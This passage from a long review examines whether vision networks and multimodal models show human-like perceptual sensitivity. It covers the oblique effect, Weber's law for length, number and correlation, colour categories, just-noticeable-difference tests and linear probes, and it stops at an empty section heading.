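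DINOv2's sensitivity was also lower in strongly textured regions, which resembles masking in people. Saini and colleagues report that their measure is less sensitive to changes in colour than to blur, as people are. However, they blur the colour in every image before the encoder processes it, because human vision has low spatial acuity for colour, so some of this agreement comes from the preprocessing. The ratings also concern distortions that people can see clearly, so a high correlation with them is not evidence about thresholds.

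### Sensitivity to tilt and hue

To study a single property, a researcher can change it and record how fast the activations move. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, defined a layer's sensitivity to the tilt θ of a striped patch as

D(θ) = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ / ∂θ)²,

where yᵢ are the layer's activations. This equals the Fisher information if each activation has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

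VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, all trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, were most sensitive to small changes in orientation near horizontal and vertical. The pattern was stronger in deeper layers. People show the same pattern, called the oblique effect. They detect small tilts more easily near horizontal and vertical than near the diagonals. Horizontal and vertical edges are also the most common in photographs.

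To test whether the images cause the pattern, Benjamin and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a copy of ImageNet with every photograph rotated by 45 degrees. The networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to horizontals and verticals, but kept part of their original preference. The researchers traced this remainder to the networks' design, in particular to pooling over a rectangular grid. Some of the apparent agreement with people is therefore a by-product of the square pixel grid, which the retina lacks.

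The result for hue is clearer. ResNet18's sensitivity to hue followed how often each hue occurs in ImageNet, and when the researchers shifted all the hues by 90 degrees and retrained the network, its sensitivity shifted too. The pixel values don't account for the uneven sensitivity, because in the HSV colour scheme the researchers used, a one-degree step in hue at fixed saturation and brightness changes one of the three pixel values by a constant amount.

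These experiments support only a loose comparison between networks and people. For tilt, Benjamin and colleagues converted published human thresholds into Fisher information and compared the shapes of the curves after rescaling. The peaks fall in the same places, but the ratio between diagonal and vertical thresholds may still differ between networks and people. For hue, they calculated human sensitivity from distances in CIELAB, not from measured thresholds, and found that the peaks roughly matched in position.

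The more recent *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) covers newer encoders, including DINOv2, DINOv3, OpenCLIP and AIMv2, but uses a different measure. It tests how well the similarity between activations follows the similarity between orientations, using striped patches at 36 orientations. In most of the encoders, the match was best in the early or middle layers, and training method mattered more than size. In the large AIMv2 model this structure had collapsed a tenth of the way through the network, while in a masked autoencoder it was still growing at the last layer.

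This is consistent with the stronger oblique effect in deeper layers, because Benjamin and colleagues rescaled each layer's curve, so a layer can become more uneven while responding less to orientation overall. Mohan and colleagues also found that individual features had tuning widths of 15 to 40 degrees, similar to neurons in the primary visual cortex. These widths are a poor guide to discrimination thresholds, because Fisher information depends on the slope of the response, and a broadly tuned unit can support very fine discrimination if its noise is small.

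*Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (Bahador, 2025) reports an oblique effect in a transformer fine-tuned to estimate the angles of lines, with the smallest errors at 180 degrees. But the training targets ran from −1 for 0 degrees to 1 for 360 degrees, so 180 degrees was in the middle of the range. A network whose uncertain estimates fell near the middle would have its smallest errors there, whatever it had learned about horizontal lines.

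### Efficient coding

The usual explanation of the human pattern is efficient coding, the idea that a sensory system with limited resources devotes more of them to common stimuli. In one version, the square root of the Fisher information matches how often each value occurs:

√F(θ) ∝ p(θ).

If vertical edges are twice as common as diagonal ones, the threshold for detecting a change in tilt should be half as large near vertical as near diagonal. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) found that Fisher information, estimated from both people's behaviour and their neural responses, was higher near horizontal and vertical, which are also more common orientations in photographs.

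Image classifiers do not obviously have limited resources, because they run without noise and can have more units in a layer than the image has pixels. Benjamin and colleagues propose that the pattern comes from gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors. They analysed a simple network trained to reproduce patches of photographs. A network that did this perfectly would copy every pixel and be equally sensitive to every pattern. But patterns that vary more across the training images are learned faster, so until training is complete, the network is more sensitive to them.

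Common orientations might also be more useful for the task, so a further experiment controlled for this. A small network learned to sort striped patches into 60 orientation classes, with enough errors added to the labels of common orientations that each orientation carried the same total information about the labels. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations.

Learning from natural images produces other human-like changes in sensitivity. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* (2025) found that after people look at one orientation for a while, they discriminate better around it and slightly better at right angles to it, but worse at other orientations. A recurrent network trained only to predict the next frame of a video showed the same pattern. The training task also affects sensitivity. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) found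 that sensitivity after training was greatest at the boundaries between categories.

These results make human-like sensitivity weaker evidence of human-like content. If any system that learns gradually from photographs tends to become more sensitive to common tilts and hues, finding this pattern in an encoder tells us more about its training images than about how it represents tilt.

### From slopes to thresholds

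A slope describes only infinitely small changes, but a threshold is a change of definite size. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, added random changes of increasing size to images and compared the squared distance the embedding moved with the squared distance predicted from the Jacobian. In every trained encoder, the ratio was about 1 for tiny changes, rose above 1 for larger ones and eventually fell. Untrained networks showed no peak. Where the ratio is 4, the embedding moves twice as far as predicted, so the Jacobian underestimates the encoder's sensitivity to changes of that size. The random changes look like faint pixel noise, and the ratio may behave differently when only hue or tilt varies.

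Human sensitivity also becomes nonlinear over larger changes. In *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features* (Green, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people judged which way a striped patch leaned. Their sensitivity rose in proportion to the tilt between 0.4 and 2.4 degrees, but hardly changed between 7 and 42 degrees. The coarse tilts appeared at low contrast in heavy noise, so tilt size was not the only difference between the two experiments. But a small convolutional network that Green and colleagues trained reproduced both results when tested on both ranges with the same contrasts and noise.

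The choice of noise is a bigger problem. Suppose a unit's activation equals the length of a line. The same network has a constant discrimination threshold if the noise is constant, but obeys Weber's law if the noise is proportional to the activation. A researcher can make a network with any smoothly increasing response match any set of human thresholds by choosing how the noise varies along the scale. Researchers usually assume independent noise of equal size in every unit because it is simple, but Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it does not generally resemble the noise in real neurons.

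Researchers can measure the noise in biological systems. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* (2024) used a model of how retinal cells' responses vary together to calculate how well the retina's output distinguishes stimuli. An ordinary encoder has no comparable noise to measure. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) therefore treats the noise and the set of stimulus changes as part of the researcher's question, and notes that changing the set changes the question. A match between an encoder and people is informative only if the researcher fixes the noise and the set of changes before looking at the human data.

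Representing tilt also takes much more than being sensitive to changes in it. Rotating a striped patch changes many pixels, so even the unprocessed pixels, with a little noise added, have plenty of Fisher information about tilt, but nobody would say that a list of pixel values represents the stripes as tilted 30 degrees.

The two paint chips show how much this matters. Suppose that a chip's hue and lightness can both vary, and that an observer knows neither. Part of the movement in the activations that a change of hue causes could equally come from a change of lightness. With equal, independent noise in every unit, the information left for hue is

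F(hue alone) = F(hue) × sin²γ,

where γ is the angle between the directions in which the activations move when hue changes and when lightness changes. At right angles, nothing is lost. At 30 degrees the threshold doubles, and at 10 degrees it is nearly six times as large. Benjamin and colleagues averaged sensitivity to hue over many levels of saturation and brightness, but each value in the average assumes an observer who already knows those levels. Their measure therefore shows how strongly a layer reacts when hue changes and everything else stays fixed, and a layer could score highly on it while confusing a more orange red with a lighter one.

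## How discriminability changes along a scale: Weber's law and category boundaries

The way a network's discrimination thresholds change along a scale is more informative than their absolute size, which depends on the researcher's choice of noise or criterion. On Beck's account, thresholds that change gradually indicate analogue content, while thresholds that stay constant or change suddenly indicate digital content.

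Suppose a network's discrimination threshold for line length is 2 millimetres at 100 millimetres, 3 at 150 and 4 at 200. The threshold grows in proportion to length, as Weber's law describes, and this change would count as gradual. A network that had learned to sort lines into short and long at 150 millimetres might instead have thresholds of 6, 1 and 6, the pattern of categorical perception. Doubling the noise would double every threshold but would not turn one pattern into the other.

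Finding a gradual profile supports analogue representation more strongly than failing to find one counts against it. For example, the two-unit code for tilt described earlier is analogue, but its threshold is the same at every tilt. A network that violates Weber's law may therefore still represent a magnitude in analogue form.

### Line length

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks*, looked for Weber's law and many other perceptual effects in image classifiers, chiefly VGG16. Since a classifier cannot report which of two lines looks longer, they recast each effect as a comparison of distances between activations. For Weber's law, they took pairs of lines and asked whether the distance between the two responses followed the absolute difference in length or the relative difference.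 Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, turned this into a score:

score = r(distance, relative change) − r(distance, absolute change),

where r is a correlation over all pairs of lines. A positive score counts as human-like.

VGG16 showed the effect after training on object recognition, but not with random weights. Training also produced mirror confusion, in which the network represents an image as more similar to its left-right reflection than to its top-bottom reflection. But training made the network less human-like in one respect. People are more sensitive to the overall shape of a figure than to its small parts, and Jacob and colleagues found the same pattern in the random network but not in the trained one.

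*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024), which presents a toolbox for running psychological experiments on networks, raises three objections to the line-length result. The effect appeared only in VGG16's late convolutional layers, there was no reliable effect for image intensity, and the test is weaker than Weber's law, which requires the threshold to be a constant fraction of the length.

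A calculation shows how much weaker it is. The calculation compares four ways a single unit could respond to length L, using lines of 10, 20, 40 and 80 millimetres. Relative change is the difference between two lengths divided by their average. The last column assumes equal noise at every length.

| Response to length L | Score | Change in threshold when length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| log L | +0.18 | × 2 (Weber's law) |
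| L to the power 0.3 | +0.05 | × 1.6 |
| Square root of L | −0.04 | × 1.4 |
| L | −0.20 | none |

The second response violates Weber's law but still gets a positive score, so the sign of the score shows only whether a network's response is closer to a logarithm or a straight line.

The choice of distance matters even more. Consider the raw pixels of two white lines on a black background, with the shorter line, of length a, lying inside the longer one, of length b. The cosine distance between the two images is

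d = 1 − √(a/b),

which depends only on the ratio of the lengths. It is about 0.01 for lines of 100 and 102 millimetres, and exactly the same for lines of 200 and 204. The Euclidean distance between the same images depends only on b − a. Raw pixels thus obey Weber's law perfectly under one measure and not at all under the other. If the lines differ in brightness instead of length, their cosine distance is zero. Biscione and colleagues' toolbox includes a set of white lines for testing Weber's law and lets researchers choose either distance, so anyone who uses cosine distance should first check how the pixels score.

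Rajesh and colleagues applied their score to the second-to-last layer of 32 networks. Among those trained on ImageNet, the effect was common in convolutional networks, and Inception v3 came very close to the human value, but no vision transformer showed it. Two transformers trained on other images, one on scenes and one on faces, did have positive scores, and the scene-trained one was the closest to people in that comparison. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that Weber's law is present only in convolutional networks. With only one transformer for each kind of image, we can't tell whether training on scenes or faces generally produces the effect. But the results do show that a transformer can produce it, and that an encoder's profile for a simple property such as length may depend on training photographs that have nothing to do with measuring lines.

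### Number

People's uncertainty about how many items they see grows in proportion to the number of items, as Weber's law predicts. *Quantum spin models for numerosity perception* puts their errors at about 20 percent for displays of up to 200 items, and notes that the law fails when the items are too crowded to tell apart.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to classify photographs and then gave it 336 images of 1 to 30 dots. In some images the dots varied in size, in others their total area and density stayed constant, and in the rest they had mixed shapes within an outline of constant size. A unit in the final convolutional layer counted as number-selective if its response depended on the number of dots but showed no statistically detectable dependence on the type of image. Of the 37,632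 units, 3,601 (9.6 percent) met this criterion, and each responded most strongly to one preferred number.

Units that preferred larger numbers responded to a wider range of numbers. On a logarithmic scale, the width of this range was nearly constant, as it is for number-selective neurons in monkeys. Square-root and cube-root scales fitted the responses about as well, so the result supports a compressed number line but does not show that the compression is logarithmic.

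Nasr and colleagues also trained a small reader network to judge from these units whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81 percent of the time on new images, where chance was 50 percent. Like people, it made more mistakes when the numbers were close and, for the same difference, when they were large. However, the second number in each training pair was always 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.3 or 1.6 times the first. The reader learned to call 14 and 20 different but was not trained on pairs as close as 19 and 20. Even with perfect information about number, it could have learned to treat any number within about 15 percent of the first as the same, and its answers would then have followed Weber's law too. The reader's behaviour therefore adds little to the evidence from the units.

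Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Nasr and colleagues found number-selective units only because they used too few images, seven for each combination of number and image type. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2 percent, and with 80 it fell to zero. They also found that 12.8 percent of the units in a network with random weights passed the original test, a larger share than in the trained network.

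The number of passing units declines because a unit passes only if the test detects no effect of image type, and more images make it possible to detect smaller effects. A unit can therefore stop passing without any change in how it responds to number. The original claim remains doubtful, however, because when Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to classify images by number, about 60 percent of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. This design can therefore produce units largely free of other influences, but the object classifier seems not to have them. Its units more likely respond to a mixture of number and properties such as dot size or spacing.

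Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave people and networks the same number-comparison task, with images that let them measure the effect of other visual features. Number mattered most for both people and networks, but the other features also affected their answers.

Zhang and Wu treat number tuning in untrained networks as a sign that the original test was faulty, whereas Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, treat it as a possible explanation of why newborn animals can estimate number. They randomly rearranged the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and still found units tuned to numbers between 1 and 30. This destroys what the network had learned about objects but keeps the overall distribution of weights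 that training produced.

Adding two responses that are not tuned to a number can produce one that is. If one unit's activity rises with the number of dots n as 1 − e^(−n/5) and then levels off, and another's falls as 1 − n/30, neither prefers a number in the middle of the range, but their sum peaks at about nine dots. The sum also falls more steeply towards smaller numbers than towards larger ones, the same asymmetry that Nasr and colleagues found. They argue that their network did not need units that simply rise or fall with number, because silencing such units changed little. But they silenced only units that had passed the test for number selectivity, so units that rise or fall with number while also responding to dot size would have remained active.

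If random weights are enough for number tuning, finding it in a trained encoder is weak evidence that the encoder represents number. Later work supports this caution. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* found that training a network on number greatly changed which units were tuned to which numbers, and that the units tuned before training were not critical afterwards. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* found that trained and untrained versions of AlexNet respond differently to the number of objects in natural scenes. A network's design may be enough to produce tuning to the number of dots on a plain background, but tuning to the number of objects in photographs seems to require learning.

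Zero is a useful test of order because an empty display has no place on a logarithmic scale. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports units in an object classifier that respond most to an empty display and less and less as the number of dots grows. Removing these units impaired the network's judgments of zero. Their graded response places zero next to one in this network, as the mirroring account of analogue representation requires, even though Weber's law doesn't apply at zero.

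Zhang and Wu's study bears on whether networks, like people, treat the first few numbers differently from larger ones. When they tested their number-trained network on dots that varied 50 percent more in size than those in training, its overall accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent. Accuracy remained high for one, two and four dots and declined for larger numbers, which resembles the human pattern. But the network could choose only among 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30. Four and six differ by half, while 28 and 30 differ by 7 percent, so Weber's law alone predicts few errors for small numbers and many for large ones. Testing for a separate small-number pattern would require comparing pairs with the same ratio, such as 2 and 3 with 20 and 30.

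*A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain* describes a network that learned to predict whether someone had added objects to a scene, removed them or only moved them. After training with at most three objects, the network represented images in distinct clusters for zero and the first few numbers, arranged in order along a line that continued to much larger numbers. If the clusters gradually blur into each other further along the line, the same representation contains both of Beck's patterns, and it would be wrong to call the network's representation of number simply "analogue" or "digital".

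### Weber-like thresholds from scatterplots

Researchers in the studies so far looked for Weber's law in a network's activations. A study from August 2026 instead obtained human-like thresholds from a much simpler system. When people choose which of two scatterplots has the stronger correlation, they need a difference of about 0.1 to be right 75 percent of the time if the weaker correlation is around 0.4, and a smaller difference if both correlations are stronger. Thresholds fall as correlation rises, so this is a case of Weber's law only if the relevant magnitude is how far the dots are from a perfect line.

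In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) passed scatterplots through a fixed bank of filters that respond to edges at several orientations and scales, then summarised the responses in about 1,000 statistics. Vision scientists use these statistics to model how people perceive texture. A linear classifier received the difference between two plots' statistics and learned to pick the plot with the higher correlation. It was trained on the true correlations, not on human judgments. For each of six baseline correlations from 0.3 to 0.8, its thresholds fell within or right next to the 95 percent confidence interval of the human data.

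The classifier has no internal or added noise. Its errors come from the stimuli, since two plots with the same correlation have their dots in different places. This is a good way to measure a threshold in a deterministic network, because the researcher varies an irrelevant feature of the image instead of choosing how to disturb the activations.

But it also suggests a less interesting source for the Weber-like profile. When someone draws n random points from a population with correlation r, the correlation in the sample varies with a standard deviation of roughly

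(1 − r²) / √n.

With 100 points per plot, as in the study, the spread of sample correlations is about 0.084 when the population correlation is 0.4 and 0.036 when it is 0.8. Someone who measured each sample's correlation perfectly and used it to judge which sample came from the more correlated population would have thresholds of about 0.08 and 0.03. The first is close to the human threshold, and the thresholds fall as correlation rises, as human thresholds do. This calculation would not apply directly if the plotting program forced each sample to have exactly the intended correlation. Even then, the filter statistics would probably vary more between loose clouds of dots than between tight ones, because they measure correlation only indirectly.

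A spreadsheet that calculated the correlations of randomly drawn samples to ten decimal places and compared them would show the same falling thresholds, although it stores every number as a string of digits. This illustrates the objection that the noise behind Weber's law may arise before the vehicle in question. Here the noise comes from the random sampling, before the image reaches any visual system.

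The study therefore weakens the inference from a Weber-like profile to an analogue vehicle. It also shows how easily analogue vehicles arise. A linear classifier computes one weighted sum of the statistics, which has to rise with correlation for the classifier to work. That sum is an analogue vehicle for correlation in the mirroring sense, and producing it took only standard filters and a few thousand labelled examples. We know this because we can inspect the classifier, not because of the profile of thresholds.

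On the use-based account of content, the filter statistics did not represent correlation before anyone trained the classifier, because nothing used them for that purpose.

### Weber's law from the decision

Noise in the stimulus can explain Weber's law only for stimuli that vary at random, so it cannot explain the law for comparisons between two plain lines. *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025) instead attributes the law to the circuit that makes the choice.

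The model has 1,000 simulated neurons, including two competing groups of 100. Each group receives random spikes at an average rate proportional to the intensity of one stimulus. Neurons within a group excite each other, while activity anywhere in the circuit increases the inhibition of every neuron. Eventually one group reaches a high firing rate and suppresses the other, which counts as a decision for the winning group's stimulus. When one group received an input of 6, the other needed about 7.3 to win 75 percent of the time, a difference of about 21 percent.

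Random spikes alone would not produce Weber's law. The variance of a random spike count equals its mean, so if an observer counted spikes for a fixed time, its threshold would grow with the square root of intensity. The circuit spent longer on weak stimuli than on strong ones, which gave it more spikes to count, and its thresholds grew roughly in proportion to intensity.

The circuit followed Weber's law most closely near threshold. To succeed two thirds of the time, it needed a difference that was close to a constant fraction of intensity. At a success rate of 85 percent, the fraction was clearly larger for weak and strong stimuli than for those in between. Experiments on pure tones have found a similar departure from the law. The model does not explain why the fraction can be 70 times as large in very dim light as in bright light.

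This explanation retains the analogue vehicle, since the firing rate of the inputs rises with intensity. But it challenges the inference from Weber's law to a particular code, such as a logarithmic response or noise that grows with the signal. Beck needs only the weaker conclusion that the vehicles mirror magnitudes, which is consistent with the model.

The model causes more problems for comparisons between people and encoders. An encoder produces an embedding but doesn't choose between two stimuli, so it has no counterpart to the decision circuit. If Weber's law in people comes from the decision, the encoder most like human vision could be one whose activations rise linearly with length. Such an encoder would get a negative score on Rajesh and colleagues' test. The transformers that failed this test might therefore be no less human-like in how they encode length than the convolutional networks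 that passed. A fairer test would attach the same decision process to both kinds of network and compare their choices.

### Colour categories

Sudden changes in discriminability seem most likely for hue, because people divide a continuous circle of hues into a few basic categories. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, 2022) tested whether a network trained only to recognise objects divides hue in a similar way. They kept the network fixed and trained new output layers to classify colours, each on a limited set of hues. They then tested these layers on hues from the rest of the circle to find the boundaries between classes.

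The borders largely stayed in place when the training hues moved. If the network represented hue evenly, each border would have moved with them, staying halfway between two training hues. A separate search, based on the idea that colours are easier to tell apart across a category boundary, found borders in similar positions. People's borders on a version of the same task largely agreed with the network's. Neither the object labels nor the new output layers gave the network human colour names, so this is good evidence that learning to recognise objects can produce an uneven, human-like division of hue.

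However, borders can be stable even without a sudden jump in the network's response. Suppose that the response changes continuously with hue, but five times as fast between 35 and 45 degrees as elsewhere, and that an output layer puts the border halfway along the response's path between two training hues. The border falls at 38 degrees if the training hues are 0 and 60 degrees, and at 42 if they are 20 and 80, so moving the training hues by 20 degrees moves the border by only 4. Classification borders show where a network is more sensitive to hue, but finding out how abruptly its sensitivity changes requires measuring thresholds on both sides.

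The result also seems hard to reconcile with Benjamin and colleagues' finding that a similar classifier was most sensitive to the most common hues in its training photographs. If sensitivity peaks at common hues, category borders should fall among them, but one might expect a common hue to be at the centre of a category. The two studies used different measures, and plotting hue frequency, sensitivity and borders for the same network would show whether their findings conflict.

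Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, used an odd-one-out task to compare networks with different training. Networks trained only on images accounted for about 80 percent of the human data, and models trained on images with text accounted for the rest. Among 24 networks trained on different visual tasks, human-like colour categories appeared mostly in those trained to recognise things or work out three-dimensional structure, and were absent in those trained on low-level tasks. Yet networks with different categories could have similar continuous responses before the final choice of the odd one out. A sharp division in a network's answers may therefore come from the step that selects an answer, while the underlying representation of hue is graded.

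### Early and late layers

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2022), in *Categorical Perception*, used series of images that change gradually from one category into another, such as from one handwritten digit to a different one, and measured how far each layer's activations moved at every step. After training, the activations moved further near the boundary between the categories than within either category. The effect was stronger in deeper layers.

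Their analysis explains the pattern with Fisher information. Let P(x) be the probability that an image at position x in the series belongs to the second category. The information that the category carries about x is

F(x) = P′(x)² / [P(x)(1 − P(x))].

If P rises from 0 to 1 along the standard logistic curve with width w, this simplifies to P(1 − P)/w², which is largest at the boundary, where P is one half. If a network's sensitivity followed this formula, its threshold at a distance of 3w from the boundary would be about 2.4 times its threshold at the boundary.

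The width w depends on how much the categories overlap. When few images are ambiguous, w is small and sensitivity changes abruptly, but as more become ambiguous, w grows and the same process produces a gentle change over most of the series. A network trained on categories can therefore show Beck's gradual pattern, the sudden one, or something in between, depending on its training images.

In series that run between labelled categories, early layers are gradual and late layers categorical, but this pattern doesn't hold for line length or number. Jacob and colleagues found Weber's law for length in late convolutional layers, and Nasr and colleagues found gradual tuning to number in the last convolutional layer of their network. ImageNet labels seldom depend on whether a line is longer than 150 millimetres or whether a scene has more than nine objects, so training does little to create boundaries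 at those values. Rajesh and colleagues followed several networks from the first layer to the last and found no steady progression towards human-like properties.

Early layers are not clearly gradual in Beck's sense either. They respond smoothly to small changes in an image, but in VGG16 their distances did not grow with length as Weber's law requires. Their activations may still mirror length.

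## What multimodal models report and what probes recover

A multimodal language model can take many of the discrimination tests that psychophysicists give to people, because it accepts several images at once and answers questions about them. Earlier networks needed workarounds such as the one in *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016), which treated an image classifier's choice among 1,000 labels as a forced choice with 1,000 options and plotted its accuracy as the image was altered more and more. With a multimodal model, a researcher can show two pictures and ask whether they differ, and can get a threshold without choosing a distance measure or adding noise. However, that threshold depends on the language model and the wording of the question as well as on the vision encoder.

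### Discrimination tests in words

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for such tests, VPA-JND, with 21,598 original images and about 489,000 altered versions. Some versions have low-level distortions such as blur, noise, JPEG compression or a change in brightness, contrast or colour saturation. Others have an added mask, an added watermark or an edited detail, and a third group shows simulated scenes from slightly different camera positions.

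Most alterations come in 50 steps of increasing strength, and JPEG compression in 100. The model receives the original image and an altered version, with a question such as "Is there any noticeable difference in contrast between the two images?" It must answer yes or no and explain why. A separate language model rejects answers whose explanation contradicts the yes or no. The threshold is the first of three consecutive steps at which the model gives a valid yes. The table compares the average thresholds of 12 people with those of the best two of 20 models.

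| Alteration | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 |
| Colour saturation | 4.18 | 9.69 | 8.93 |
| Brightness | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 |
| JPEG compression (100 steps) | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 |
| Mask | 1.02 | 8.94 | 8.38 |
| Text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 |
| Camera angle | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
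| Camera distance | 1.83 | 4.83 | 3.67 |

The gap between the models and people varied widely by type of change. The models needed about twice as large a change in saturation or brightness as people did, and a text watermark more than ten times as strong. They almost matched people on blur and camera angle, and had lower thresholds than people for JPEG compression.

The agreement between people and models on blur and camera angle means little, because both noticed nearly every altered image. The human thresholds are within a quarter of a step of the weakest alteration in the set, so the test was too easy to reveal a difference. Human thresholds were also close to the weakest alteration for masks and watermarks, so the true gap there may be larger than the table shows.

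People and models also did different tasks. For human participants, the display alternated between the original image and the altered version, and they looked for the weakest distortion that made the image flicker. Flicker reveals a change directly, whereas the models received the two images side by side in a prompt and had to compare them. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from this difference in method.

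A bigger problem is that this procedure gives low thresholds to any model that tends to answer yes. Chen and colleagues describe no trials with two identical images, which would reveal this tendency. A model that ignored the images and answered yes half the time would, on average, start its first run of three yeses at about step 12, a better score than GPT-4o's for contrast. One that answered yes nine times out of ten would score below 2. GPT-4o was clearly not answering at random, since its thresholds range from about 1 to 41, but it may say yes more readily to some questions than to others. This could explain why it did better than people on JPEG compression. Reda and colleagues avoided the problem in their scatterplot study by having both people and the model choose between two plots, and by fitting the same type of curve to both sets of choices.

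Some high thresholds are unrelated to vision. The three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision use the same type of vision encoder with language models of 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and their thresholds for noise were 49.7, 49.1 and 7.9 respectively. More than 80 percent of the answers from the two smaller versions were invalid, often because part of the required answer was missing, and the procedure counts an invalid answer as a failure to notice the difference. Naming the type of distortion in the question also lowered thresholds for blur, by an average of 38 percent across the four models compared.

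The 16 open models in the study date from August 2024 to January 2025, and the four proprietary ones are about as old. The thresholds therefore describe an early generation of multimodal models and matter less for future tests than the weaknesses of the method do.

### Answers that cluster on round numbers

Asking a model how much two images differ reveals more than asking whether they differ, because the pattern of errors shows whether its answers are graded. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models two photographs of an object on a turntable and asked how far it had turned. GPT-5.4, the newest of the models (released in March 2026), detected whether the object had turned with 97.9 percent accuracy, but sorted rotations into small, medium and large with only 53.1 percent accuracy. People sorted them with 88.9 percent accuracy, and guessing would give 33.3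 percent.

Asked to pick the exact angle from nine options, people were right only 56.5 percent of the time, but they usually confused neighbouring angles, such as 30 and 45 degrees. Their confusions declined gradually as the difference in angle grew, as one would expect of analogue content. Three open models showed no such gradual decline. They chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 92 to nearly 100 percent of cases, and did the same when the researchers removed the images, so the preference came largely from the language model. The models weren't simply rounding, because they often answered 90 degrees for rotations close to 0 or 180. Their answers separated zero from non-zero rotation but carried little information about anything finer.

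In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) found similar clustering in a task that depends on texture alone. They showed six families of open models a folded surface covered with dots and asked for its slant. People underestimate slant in such images, but their estimates rise smoothly with the true value. The models mostly answered with a few values, such as 0 and 45 degrees, whatever the slant. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't help, and neither did averaging ten answers to the same question. Averaging would have helped if the models had been making random errors around a graded estimate.

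The researchers speculate that the clustering is partly due to how language models are trained. Training rewards the model for predicting the exact next piece of text and does not measure how far a wrong number is from the right one. An answer that is one degree out may therefore earn no more credit than one that is 40 degrees out. If this is right, the clustering partly reflects how models learn to write numbers, and the vision encoder may still represent slant in fine detail, though testing this requires a probe.

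### From a probe's error to its grain

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects images with known values, records the network's activations and looks for the weights that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α|W|²,

where yᵢ is the true value for image i, ŷᵢ the probe's estimate and W the weights. The second term discourages large weights, and α sets how strongly. This method, called ridge regression, is useful when an embedding has more numbers than there are training images, since a probe without the penalty could then fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Because tilt is circular, the probe should estimate cos(2θ) and sin(2θ) instead of θ itself.

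Many studies report a probe's success as R², the share of the variation in the true values that its estimates explain. R² is a poor measure of grain because it depends on the range of the stimuli. If a probe's errors have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, R² is 0.997 when tilts are spread evenly over 180 degrees but only 0.25 when they are spread evenly over 12 degrees.

The average error in degrees is more useful, and we can convert it into a rough discrimination threshold. If the errors are normally distributed and independent across images, comparing the probe's estimates for two images will identify the more tilted one 75 percent of the time when their true tilts differ by about 1.2 times the mean absolute error. A probe with a mean error of 2 degrees thus has a threshold of about 2.4 degrees. But if it overestimates every tilt by the same 2 degrees, the errors cancel in the comparison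 and the threshold may be close to zero. Because accuracy doesn't determine fineness of grain, researchers who want to measure the grain should test pairs of close values directly.

Probe results also need several controls, including a comparison with random labels. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled labels and counted a result as meaningful only if it beat 95 percent of the shuffled versions. The test images should also differ from the training images in everything except the property of interest. Wang and colleagues tested their probes only on objects absent from the training set, so the probes could not succeed by memorising how a particular chair looks at each angle. For questions about grain, the test should include values between the training values, since a probe that has learned ten separate tilts may fail on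 an eleventh.

The most important baseline is the image itself, because decoding tilt from an encoder with a probe may show only that the encoder preserved information already in the pixels. Comparing the result with probes on raw pixels and on an untrained network shows how much easier training has made tilt to decode.

A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) used grey photographs to test whether probes could recover an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana. The probes did worse on the vision encoder of the multimodal model Molmo, after multimodal training, than on the original CLIP encoder. On the first layer of Molmo's language model, they did about as well as on the original CLIP encoder. The language model receives the image only through the vision encoder, so whatever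 distinguished the objects must have been in that encoder's output, in a form that the linear probe could not use.

*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) presents a method for calculating how many neurons a linear readout would need to recover a continuous value to a chosen accuracy. The paper applies the method to object size and position in recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. The same calculation for a vision encoder would show whether a linear readout could recover fine detail from a few activations or would need to combine hundreds.

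### Encoder and answer on the same property

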